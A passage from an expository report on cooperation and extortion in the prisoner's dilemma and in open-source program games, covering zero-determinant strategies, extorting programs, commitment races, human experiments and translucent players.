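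Proof assistants such as Lean already divide the work in this way. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, ordinary Python code proposes possible equilibria and Lean checks them, so a mistake in the Python code can't lead to a false result. Duclaux and colleagues' proofs about DUPOC and other programs run to about 159,000 lines, most of which language models wrote. Readers can rely on these proofs without trusting the models or studying every line, but they need to trust Lean and the library of logic that the proofs build on. They also need to check that ten definitions mean what they should, because a valid proof could still be about the wrong program or the wrong kind of cooperation.

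Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left open whether code written by language models could meet this standard. Duclaux and colleagues' work is encouraging, but the programs were only a few lines long, and the models wrote the proofs rather than the strategies.

Programmers have a reason to take this trouble if they expect to meet DUPOC. A program scores 3 against DUPOC if DUPOC can prove that it will cooperate. A program that cooperates but is too complicated for DUPOC to prove this scores 0, and one that defects scores 1. Critch and colleagues see this as a strength, because programs like DUPOC reward others for being legible without opening themselves to exploitation.

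Being easy to read doesn't protect a program from exploitation. CooperateBot is the easiest cooperator to check, but PrudentBot exploits it. To deter defection, a program must be one that others can check both reciprocates cooperation and doesn't cooperate with defectors.

How an author writes a rule can matter as much as the rule itself. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CUPOD's, so DUPOC may be unable to confirm within its budget that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. If CupodTrollBot instead compared the two texts character by character, it would make the same moves, but DUPOC could confirm its cooperation with a short proof, and both would score 3.

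## How does extortion work in the repeated game?

PrudentBot can exploit only opponents that cooperate unconditionally. In the repeated game, a player can also exploit someone who is free to retaliate, by ensuring that the victim scores lower by retaliating than by giving in. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that the exploiter needs to remember only the last round.

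Press found the first of these strategies by accident. In Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the result, he recalls that a program he had written to search for stable strategies kept crashing. It was built on the false assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. He showed this to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later.

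### Four probabilities

A memory-one strategy chooses its move using only the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round: both players cooperated (CC), only the other player defected (CD), only the player using the strategy defected (DC), or both defected (DD). Tit for Tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1).

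Press and Dyson's main example is the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). If Alice plays it against Bob, she defects after an average of 2 in 13 rounds of mutual cooperation. After a round in which only she defected, she cooperates about a quarter of the time. After both defect, she keeps defecting at least until Bob cooperates.

If Bob always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. Let c be the share of rounds in which Alice cooperates. Then c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11. Alice averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73 points a round, and Bob averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Mutual defection would give each 1 point, so Alice's surplus over that is 30/11 and Bob's is 10/11, a ratio of 3 to 1.

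### Why Bob can't change the ratio

This ratio holds in a long game whatever Bob does. Press and Dyson proved it by choosing Alice's probabilities so that a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of numbers, equals zero, so they called such strategies **zero-determinant strategies**. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a simpler proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The proof tracks how Alice's chance of cooperating changes from one round to the next, counting a move she has already made as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected.

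| This round (Alice, Bob) | Alice's chance of cooperating next | Change | Alice's surplus minus three times Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Alice's chance of cooperating always stays between 0 and 1, so the expected changes over N rounds add up to at most 1 in either direction, and their average is at most 1/N. This average shrinks to zero as the game goes on, so the average of the last column does too. In the long run, Alice's average surplus is therefore three times Bob's.

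This argument doesn't depend on Bob's strategy, so he can't escape the ratio by acting randomly or by remembering the whole game. It also shows how quickly the surpluses approach the ratio. After 1,000 rounds, the expected difference between Alice's surplus and three times Bob's is at most 0.026 points a round.

Bob can still choose how large both surpluses are:

| Bob's strategy | Alice's average | Bob's average |
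|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit for Tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates in half of rounds, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Cooperates in 90 percent of rounds, at random | 3.53 | 1.84 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Tit for Tat does no better than permanent defection here. Its long-run average payoff always equals its opponent's, so the two surpluses must be equal. They must also be in a 3 to 1 ratio, which is possible only if both are zero.

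Bob can't do better than always cooperating. In any round, three times Alice's payoff plus twice Bob's is 15 if Bob cooperates and at most 10 if he defects, so three times Alice's average payoff plus twice Bob's is at most 15. Since Alice's average is always 2 less than three times Bob's, Bob's average can't exceed 21/11, which is what he gets by cooperating every round.

### How much Alice can demand

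The ratio of the two surpluses is the **extortion factor**, χ. With the usual payoffs, Alice can enforce any χ of 1 or more by playing

(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0).

Here φ is any positive number up to 1/(4χ + 1). It controls how strongly Alice reacts to each round, but it doesn't affect the ratio. In the example above, χ is 3 and φ is 1/26. If χ is 1 and φ is 1/5, the formula gives Tit for Tat, the fair member of an otherwise unfair family.

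Against a full cooperator, Alice averages (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and Bob averages (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). Raising χ from 3 to 5 increases Alice's score from 3.73 to 3.94 and reduces Bob's from 1.91 to 1.59. As χ grows, Alice's score approaches but never reaches 13/3, or about 4.33, and Bob's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero. By setting a high χ, Alice therefore risks losing much of Bob's cooperation for a small gain.

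Other zero-determinant strategies fix the opponent's score. If Alice plays (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), every opponent averages exactly 2 points per round in the long run. Alice can set Bob's average anywhere from 1 to 3 this way, but she can't fix her own. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described strategies like this in their 1997 paper *Equal Pay for all Prisoners*.

### Adapting or refusing

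Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent, one of which adjusts his strategy whenever this raises his score, without considering why the extortioner plays as she does. They simulated ten such opponents against an extortioner with χ = 5. All ten raised their scores in small steps until they reached the outcome that was best for the extortioner. Press and Dyson thought this would always happen with the usual payoffs, but they didn't prove it.

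The other kind of opponent realises that Alice chose her strategy and might change it. For him, the repeated game is an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both worse off. If Bob stops cooperating and plays Tit for Tat, he loses 0.91 points a round, but Alice loses 2.73. If this persuades her to cooperate from then on, both get 3 points a round.

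Refusing to give in to extortion makes sense for Bob only if Alice is watching and might change her strategy. Press and Dyson advise an extortioner whose opponent adapts to leave the strategy running and stop watching the game. If Alice does this, Bob only loses points by resisting. Extortion therefore depends on Alice's commitment to her strategy as well as on the payoffs, and Bob can try to commit too. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) proposes "unbending" strategies, which do not adapt to an extortioner and so leave the extortioner to adapt instead.

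### When extortioners meet each other

Press and Dyson called the adapting opponent "evolutionary". In a discussion with them, Sigmund and Nowak objected that only populations evolve. A successful strategy becomes more common in a population, so it increasingly meets copies of itself. When two extortioners meet, each would need a surplus several times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they end up defecting forever.

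This makes a population of extortioners easy for cooperators to enter. With χ = 3, extortioners score 1 against each other, while a single newcomer who always cooperates scores 1.91 against each of them. Each extortioner also scores more against the newcomer, but in only one of its matches, so in a population of five or more the newcomer has a higher average score than the extortioners.

With fewer than four players, the extortioners stay ahead because that one match is a large part of each extortioner's total. Hilbe and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated populations that could adopt any memory-one strategy. Extortion did well in very small populations but not in those of more than about ten.

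Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. An extortioner and a permanent defector score the same against each other, so extortioners can spread by chance among defectors. Unlike defectors, they respond to cooperation, so win-stay, lose-shift can then take over. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) similarly describes extortion in large populations as a passing stage between selfish and more generous strategies.

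Extortion lasts longer when extortioners belong to one population and their victims to another, because extortioners then never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled host animals playing against microbes that live inside them. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to use extortion and took more than 90 percent of the surplus on average. The hosts benefited from evolving slowly because the microbes had to adapt to strategies that hardly changed. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other.

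### Generosity with the same control

A player can use the same kind of control to be generous. A generous zero-determinant strategy fixes the ratio between how far the two players' scores fall below the mutual cooperation payoff, instead of how far they rise above the mutual defection payoff, and its player takes the larger loss. For example, a player using (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) falls three times as far below 3 points as the opponent does. Against a permanent defector, the player averages 0.69 points, which is 2.31 short, and the defector averages 2.23, which is 0.77 short. The defector would do better by cooperating, which would give both of them 3.

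This strategy can never outscore its opponent in a long game, but two copies that start by cooperating get 3 points each, while two extortioners get 1 each. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied how such strategies fare in populations. In their version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. They call a strategy robust if natural selection never favours a new strategy replacing it.

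In a population of N players, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if its loss is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times its opponent's. This limit is about 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 as the population grows, so a strategy that loses three times as much as its opponent is too generous to be robust. If there are more than two players, selection can replace any extortionate strategy with a robust generous one.

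Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations that could adopt any memory-one strategy. All but the very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than they would have by chance. These strategies make up only a tiny fraction of all memory-one strategies, so the populations may still have spent most of their time elsewhere. Selection also strongly favoured strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift.

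*Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2012) reports a tournament of 19 strategies that also showed the contrast between extortion and generosity. Extort-2, an extortioner with χ = 2, won many matches but had a low total score, while its generous counterpart, ZDGTFT-2, won few matches but scored highly. In the usual evolutionary models, strategies spread according to their scores, and the number of opponents they beat matters only in very small populations. This counts against Dyson's conclusion that evolution would favour the extortioner.

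In a later tournament of 204 strategies, *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) measured how closely each strategy's play resembled extortion. The strategies that won the most matches behaved like extortioners, but often got stuck in mutual defection. The highest scorers extorted only weaker opponents. Axelrod's advice not to envy the other player's score therefore holds up well against fixed extortion, but a player who can tell opponents apart can profit from extorting some of them.

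### Do people give in?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer strategies. Two were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two were generous, with the same factors applied to losses. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that they were playing a computer. Each point was worth 10 cents.

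The extortioners outscored the students they played but earned less than the generous strategies. The stronger extortioner averaged 1.92 points a round and its opponents about 1.28, while the stronger generous strategy averaged 2.37 and its opponents about 2.80. Students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7 percent against the generous strategies. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous strategy.

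Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lowered their own score by about 0.11 points a round and the computer's by 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had influenced their choices.

Simple reciprocity could explain much of the result too. Students cooperated 81.1 percent of the time after the computer had cooperated and 22.0 percent after it had defected. The extortioners always opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, while the generous strategies opened with cooperation. A student who played something like Tit for Tat would have ended up defecting against the extortioners and cooperating with the generous strategies, without working out whether either was unfair.

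In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would give in to extortion under other conditions. They had 256 students play against the stronger extortioner or the stronger generous strategy for 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of them that their opponent was a computer.

The generous strategy earned more against students who didn't know this, by a wider margin over 500 rounds than over 60. Against students who did know, the two strategies earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous strategy 2.26. Students cooperated with the extortioner in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, slightly more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

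Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness from a machine. But people may also expect a computer to keep playing the same strategy however much they resist, so they see nothing to gain by refusing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who never changed strategy.

People sometimes extort a partner who has less power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) classified 13 of 29 players in a stronger position as extortioners because they cooperated less than their partners. The extortioners cooperated in 37.1 percent of rounds, yet their partners still cooperated in 59.2 percent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 stronger players earned 22.1. The players chose how to behave, so the two groups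 of stronger players may have differed in other ways.

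## Can an inspectable program extort?

In the repeated game, an extortioner arranges things so that her opponent can raise his own score only by raising hers by more. A program can do the same in a single game:

*With probability 1 − r, defect. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's source code and copy its action.*

This program differs from grounded FairBot only in that it ends a chain of simulations by defecting instead of cooperating. Suppose Alice submits it with r = 0.6, and Bob's program cooperates with probability p. Alice's program then cooperates with probability 0.6p. Bob averages 1 + 1.4p − 0.6p² points, and Alice averages 1 + 3.4p − 0.6p².

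| Chance that Bob's program cooperates | Alice's score | Bob's score | Alice's surplus over 1, divided by Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 1.55 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 1.80 | 3.5 |

Bob's best reply is to cooperate every time. An author who improved his program in small steps would also end up with one that always cooperates, like the adapting opponents that Press and Dyson simulated.

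Alice scores less if she sets r too low. If Bob cooperates with probability p, he averages 1 + (4r − 1)p − rp² points, so full cooperation is his best reply only if r is at least 1/2. At r = 1/2, Alice gets 4 points and Bob gets 1.5. If she lowers r to 0.4, Bob does best by cooperating 75 percent of the time, and her score falls to 3.48.

Alice could demand more if she saw Bob's real move before making her own. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan, 2019) studies a leader who promises to always answer defection with defection, but to answer cooperation with cooperation only some of the time. The follower moves first. With the usual payoffs, the follower gains by cooperating whenever the leader reciprocates with probability above 1/3. The leader can therefore get almost 4.33 points and leave the follower barely more than 1. No zero-determinant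 extortioner can get more than this. Alice's program has to leave Bob more because it copies a simulated move, which can differ from his real one if his program randomises.

### How close is this to a zero-determinant strategy?

Alice's program corresponds to a repeated-game strategy that defects in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. All of its advantage comes from the first round, when it gets 5 points and a cooperator gets 0. That round would hardly matter in a 200-round game, but here it counts for 40 percent of the average payoff because Alice chose r, which determines how long the imaginary game lasts.

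*Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* proves that when a game has a fixed chance of ending after each round, a true extortioner must defect in the first round and after every mutual defection. It is therefore never the first to cooperate.

However, Alice's program doesn't fix the ratio between the two surpluses, as the last column of the table shows. It would if payoffs were additive, meaning that cooperating always lowered a player's own score by one fixed amount and raised the other player's by another. With the usual payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's score by 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If T were 4, it would always lower the player's score by 1 point and raise the other player's by 3. Alice's surplus would then be 2.4p and Bob's 0.8p, a ratio of 3 to 1 whatever Bob did.

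When T is 5, a strategy that fixes an unequal ratio has to take its own last move into account. A program that simulates only its opponent can't do this, but the programs that Cooper and colleagues designed for players who share random numbers can, because they reconstruct the whole history.

### Extortion against other programs

Two copies of the extorting program always defect against each other. Each can cooperate only by copying the other's cooperation, and every chain of simulations ends in a defection.

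Grounded FairBot does a little better. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates with probability x = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6x, which gives x ≈ 0.12. The extorting program cooperates about 7 percent of the time. The last column of the table, which assumes large proof budgets, shows what Alice would have scored by submitting DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

| Bob's program | Extorting program's score | Bob's score | DUPOC's score against the same program |
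|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3.80 | 1.80 | 3 |
| Grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | 1.39 | 1.15 | 3 |
| DUPOC | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The extorting program | 1 | 1 | 1 |

DUPOC defects against an extorting program that defects 40 percent of the time, because it can't prove that the program will cooperate. CUPOD also defects against the extorting program, even though it cooperates unless it finds proof of defection. If there is a proof that the extorting program defects against CUPOD, then CUPOD defects, and the extorting program defects too, either outright or by copying CUPOD's move. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so CUPOD finds it and defects.

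The extorting program never averages a lower score than its opponent, but in this table it scores higher than DUPOC does only when the opponent is CooperateBot. An author who expected to face reciprocating programs would have no reason to submit it.

### An unequal program equilibrium

The extorting program and CooperateBot are not a program equilibrium, because Alice could switch to DefectBot and score 5. Bob can prevent this with a different program:

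*If the opponent's source code is exactly the extorting program with r = 0.6, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

Alice now gets 3.8 points, and she would get at most 1 with any other program. Bob gets 1.8, the most that anyone can score against the extorting program. Neither can gain by switching programs, so this is a program equilibrium.

Bob's program stops Alice from taking either more or less than the agreed share. If she relented and submitted CooperateBot, his program would defect against her, so the victim's own code helps keep the unfair arrangement in place.

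In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld uses the same split to show how much the folk theorem for programs allows. If both programs compare texts, Alice could cooperate just over a third of the time and leave Bob with barely more than 1 point. The result isn't limited to source code. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues prove in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that players in any two-player game can reach the same wide range of outcomes if they can make their commitments conditional on each other's.

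Equal cooperation, extortion by Alice, extortion by Bob and mutual defection are therefore all equilibria. Babajanyan and colleagues show that the exploiting arrangement never has a higher total payoff than the best fair one. Here the totals are 5.6 points for extortion and 6 for equal cooperation. But an arrangement can be an equilibrium without having the larger total.

### Who commits first?

To see what decides between these outcomes, suppose Alice chooses between the extorting program and DUPOC. Bob can refuse extortion by submitting DUPOC, or give in by submitting a version of DUPOC that also cooperates with the extorting program. Each cell gives Alice's score, then Bob's.

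| | Bob gives in | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice extorts | 3.8, 1.8 | 1, 1 |
| Alice plays fair | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

When one player publishes a program first and can't change it, the other does best by adapting to it. Bob does best by giving in if Alice has committed to the extorting program, and Alice does best by playing fair if Bob has committed to DUPOC.

Whichever program Alice has submitted, Bob never scores more by refusing than by giving in. Refusing can help him only by influencing her choice, so she has to learn of his refusal, or at least expect it, before she commits. In a strict program game, neither author submits first, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to submit.

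The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* traces the idea from Schelling through Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote MIRROR), whose 1971 metagames let only one player at a time make their action depend on the other's. Program games let both players do so at once.

In *Commitment and Extortion* (2007), Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer work out the best conditional commitment when players commit in a known order. They call this commitment an extortion, whether or not it is fair. With two players, the first to commit starts with the outcome they like best and threatens the harshest punishment for anything else. If the other player would rather take the punishment, the first player moves on to the next-best outcome.

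In the prisoner's dilemma, this procedure leads to mutual cooperation, a surprisingly fair result. Alice would most like to defect while Bob cooperates, but that gives him 0 points, and he can get 1 by defecting despite her threat. Her next choice is mutual cooperation, which gives Bob 3 points, so her threat to defect is enough to make him cooperate. If she can commit only to definite actions, her best "extortion" is therefore to promise to copy Bob's move, and both get 3 points. To get more, she has to commit to a random choice.

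Harrenstein and colleagues also prove that committing first never hurts in a two-player game with conditional commitments, though it can with three players. In their example, two players have identical preferences, but one is poorly placed to threaten the third. If the weak player commits first, the third player can hold both to 1 point. If the well-placed ally commits first and the weak player last, both get 2.

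### How open code helps the extortioner

A promise to cooperate 60 percent of the time is hard to verify from behavior alone. Babajanyan and colleagues note that in repeated play, a follower would need a long record of moves to learn whether the leader was cheating. With open code, Bob can read the number 0.6 in Alice's program before they play, even if they play only once. Open code therefore lets a player commit credibly to the randomized play that extortion requires.

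Harrenstein and colleagues count any software that its owner can't reprogram during play as a commitment. Alice doesn't need a reputation for stubbornness if Bob can see that she can't change her program during play.

If players can still cheat, an extortionate deal can be more stable than a fair one. Suppose Alice could secretly swap in DefectBot after Bob's program had read her code. Cheating would gain her 2 points if both had agreed to cooperate, but only 1.2 if an extortionate deal was already giving her 3.8. Babajanyan and colleagues conclude that a follower may sometimes prefer unfair terms because the leader is more likely to keep to them. This is true only if the fair deal would break down. If the code is binding, Bob gains nothing by accepting worse terms for the sake of stability.

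### How open code helps the victim

Alice can see Bob's refusal just as he can see her threat. If he refuses, she loses 2.8 points and he loses only 0.8. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, when one player ends mutual cooperation to punish the other, both lose the same amount.

Refusal works best as a general policy that Bob adopts before anyone makes a demand. Once a demand has arrived and is final, Bob gets more by giving in. Oesterheld compares a country's rule against negotiating with terrorists to a line in its source code, because the rule fixes the country's response before any terrorist decides whether to make a demand. DUPOC's code also fixes its response in advance, although nothing in the code refers to extortion.

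Bob could also protect himself by not looking at Alice's program until his own is final. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* explains why looking can hurt him. Simulating another player is like giving up some of your own payoff to have that player commit to a move. A commitment can't influence someone who hasn't seen it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed this deliberate ignorance as a defence. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the essay's solution might keep a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

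*The Commitment Races problem* describes how badly things could go when each side commits without knowing the other's commitment. For example, two AI systems might each commit to punishing bullies heavily but differ slightly on which demands count as bullying. Each then makes a request it considers reasonable, and the other punishes it. Alice and Bob face a smaller version of this if both submit extorting programs at the same time, because each then gets 1 point.

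### Refusing just enough

Bob has options between giving in and defecting every time. Oesterheld suggests answering a biased offer by cooperating somewhat, but punishing the offer enough that it isn't worth making. The table shows how this would work against the extorting program with r = 0.6.

| How often Bob cooperates with the extorting program | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.80 | 1.80 |
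| Two times in three | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| 60 percent of the time | 2.82 | 1.62 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If Bob's program cooperates fully with fair programs but only 60 percent of the time with this extortionate one, Alice scores more by playing fair. If she extorts him anyway, Bob loses 0.18 points by partially refusing rather than giving in, compared with 0.8 points if he carries out DUPOC's threat.

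Bob's program has to fit its response to the demand, which is difficult. A program that cooperated 60 percent of the time with everyone would give DefectBot 3.4 points. Bob's program therefore has to predict what the other program will do, and a single simulation shows only one cooperation or defection. It would have to read r in the other program's code or run many simulations.

Partial refusal also reduces the points lost to honest disagreements. *Cooperative Oracles* gives an example in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give that player 1.1 points and the other 0.8. Each will let the other get at most 0.8 points, and lowers that limit by 0.1 for every point their own score falls short of 1.1. These demands conflict, but in the best outcome both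 accept, each cooperates about 77 percent of the time and gets about 0.77 points. They would have got 1 point each by cooperating fully and nothing if both had refused outright.

Another approach is to limit what players may commit to. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on safe Pareto improvements, which restrict players' commitments in ways that are guaranteed not to harm any player.

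### Do people use the power to refuse?

In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested visible refusal in an ultimatum game over 12 euros. The proposer offered a split in whole euros. If the responder rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. If both players are self-interested, the proposer should get the whole sum, because the responder gains nothing by rejecting an offer.

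In a second version, the responder first announced a minimum that neither player could override. Responders demanded about half, although in theory they should have demanded 10 euros and gotten them. In a third version, both players could commit at the same time, and both tended to claim half. In the later rounds of these two versions, almost every game ended in agreement, while players of the ordinary ultimatum game kept losing money to rejected offers.

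These results are encouraging for visible refusal and suggest that simultaneous commitments need not end in disaster. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the players' restraint. Program authors who care only about their own scores might show less restraint. An even split of 12 euros is also an obvious point of agreement. Mutual cooperation is a similar one in the prisoner's dilemma, so overlapping demands are probably more dangerous in games where the players disagree about what is fair.

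## What if players can see only part of each other?

Programs in a program game can read each other's whole source code. People, companies and large neural networks usually see much less of each other. They may know the other player's reputation, notice signs of nervousness, or know that both run on similar software.

The simplest way to model this is as a chance of being found out. Suppose Alice and Bob both intend to cooperate. If Alice switches to defecting, Bob notices with probability α before he moves, and then he defects too. Alice gets R by cooperating. By defecting, she gets T if Bob doesn't notice and P if he does. Cooperating is at least as good when

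R ≥ (1 − α)T + αP,

which means

α ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

### The same threshold as grim trigger

Grim trigger's threshold for δ is also (T − R)/(T − P). The expressions match because a defector in either game gets a mixture of T and P. In the repeated game, the first round makes up a share 1 − δ of the expected number of rounds, so a defector averages (1 − δ)T + δP per round.

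In both games, a larger temptation makes cooperation harder to sustain. CliqueBot avoids this because it detects every change to the other program, so α equals 1.

Despite the match, a chance of being noticed can't simply replace a chance of meeting again, because Grim trigger responds to a defection that has already happened, while Bob responds to signs of what Alice is about to do and may misread them. Suppose he also defects in a fraction f of the games in which she cooperates. Cooperating then earns her only 3(1 − f) on average, and α has to be at least 1/2 + 3f/4. With f = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.575.

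Alice can also try to lower α by hiding her intentions, whereas a player can't usually change δ by being more careful. The model also assumes that Bob can still change his move after noticing, but that Alice can't then respond.

### Translucent players

The philosopher David Gauthier used partial visibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to argue that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate. He called people translucent if others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. He compared a "straightforward maximiser", who defects whenever it pays, with a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate back.

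Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one with probability q, and gets exploited. If a share r of the population is constrained, then with the usual payoffs constrained maximisers score more when

2rp > 4rq + (1 − r)q.

Mutual cooperation gives a player 2 points more than the 1 point from mutual defection, exploiting someone gives 4 more, and being exploited gives 1 less. If half the population is constrained and p is 0.8, q has to be below 0.32. If almost everyone is constrained and they always recognise each other, q has to be below 1/2, which is the same as the detection threshold. The argument therefore depends on straightforward maximisers being fairly bad at passing for constrained ones.

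Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, apply the idea to single decisions. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm a small amount r, and being sued costs it a larger amount p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board. It believes that a decision to sue will leak with probability ε, and that the other firm will sue if it finds out. Neither firm sues if pε > r. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might similarly benefit from spying on each other.

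In standard game theory, Alice has one belief about what Bob will do and compares her possible actions against it. In Halpern and Pass's theory, she has a separate belief about what Bob would do for each action she might switch to. Her intended action is rational if, given these beliefs, she expects it to earn at least as much as any switch would.

Treating leaks as extra moves in the game would be much more complicated. Bob's response might also leak, and so might Alice's response to that, with no natural end. The beliefs in Halpern and Pass's model describe only where this process would settle.

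If all players are rational in this sense and expect each other to remain so after any switch, the theory rules out very little. It excludes an action only if its best payoff is lower than another action's worst payoff, then repeats the test on the remaining actions. Cooperating can earn 3 points and defecting can earn as little as 1, so both survive. The theory shows that rational players may cooperate, but it doesn't predict that they will. It does limit which outcomes can be equilibria. *Translucent Players* (2016), a conference paper that builds on the theory, notes that one player cooperating while the other defects is not an equilibrium, because the cooperator gets 0 points and could be sure of at least 1 by defecting.

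### Does translucency explain human cooperation?

An earlier version of that paper, *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014), used the idea to explain why people cooperate in one-off laboratory games. Players in these experiments are usually anonymous and sit at separate computers, so nobody can detect a change of mind. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring beliefs to the laboratory from everyday life, where their faces and behaviour often give them away. As possible support, they cite evidence that people give more and litter less when they can see a picture of watching eyes.

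In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will cooperate with probability β, and that he would notice a switch to defection with probability α. She expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting, so she should cooperate if and only if

αβb ≥ c.

With this report's usual payoffs, the condition becomes α ≥ 1/4 + 1/(4β). The threshold for α is 1/2 when Alice is sure that Bob will cooperate, and 3/4 when she thinks he is as likely to defect as to cooperate. If β is below 1/3, she should defect even if he would certainly notice.

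To turn this condition into predictions, Capraro and Halpern assume that people's values of α and β vary widely. Cooperation should then become more common as b rises or c falls, and in experiments it does.

The model also correctly predicts that group size has opposite effects in two other games. In a public goods game, each of N players has a dollar and can contribute to a common pool, and every dollar contributed returns ρ dollars to each player. Cooperating is rational when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.5, αβ has to be 1 with two players but only at least 0.1 with eleven, so larger groups should cooperate more. When firms compete on price, however, one defector can take the whole market, so larger groups should cooperate less.

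This also fits an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which 63 percent of people defected when they didn't know the other player's choice and 90 percent defected when they did. Someone who already knows the other's choice has no reason to worry that their own intentions will affect it.

This is only modest evidence for translucency, because researchers already knew about these patterns. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a model by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same patterns in these games. They suggest telling the two explanations apart with a game in which a player either takes money from someone or gives the same amount away. About 25 percent of people gave it away, which the Charness and Rabin model doesn't predict. But translucency explains this only if we also assume that those people expected others to approve.

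Capraro and Halpern also list predictions they believed nobody had tested, and say researchers still need to check whether people believe they are translucent. A false belief would be a poor basis for cooperation for program authors, because an author who learned that α was zero would do better by submitting DefectBot.

### Programs that see only a similarity score

Programs may be able to cooperate even if all they know about each other is how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each program receives a single number measuring how much it differs from its opponent. A trusted mediator might provide this number, or the programs might be able to tell that they share a code base.

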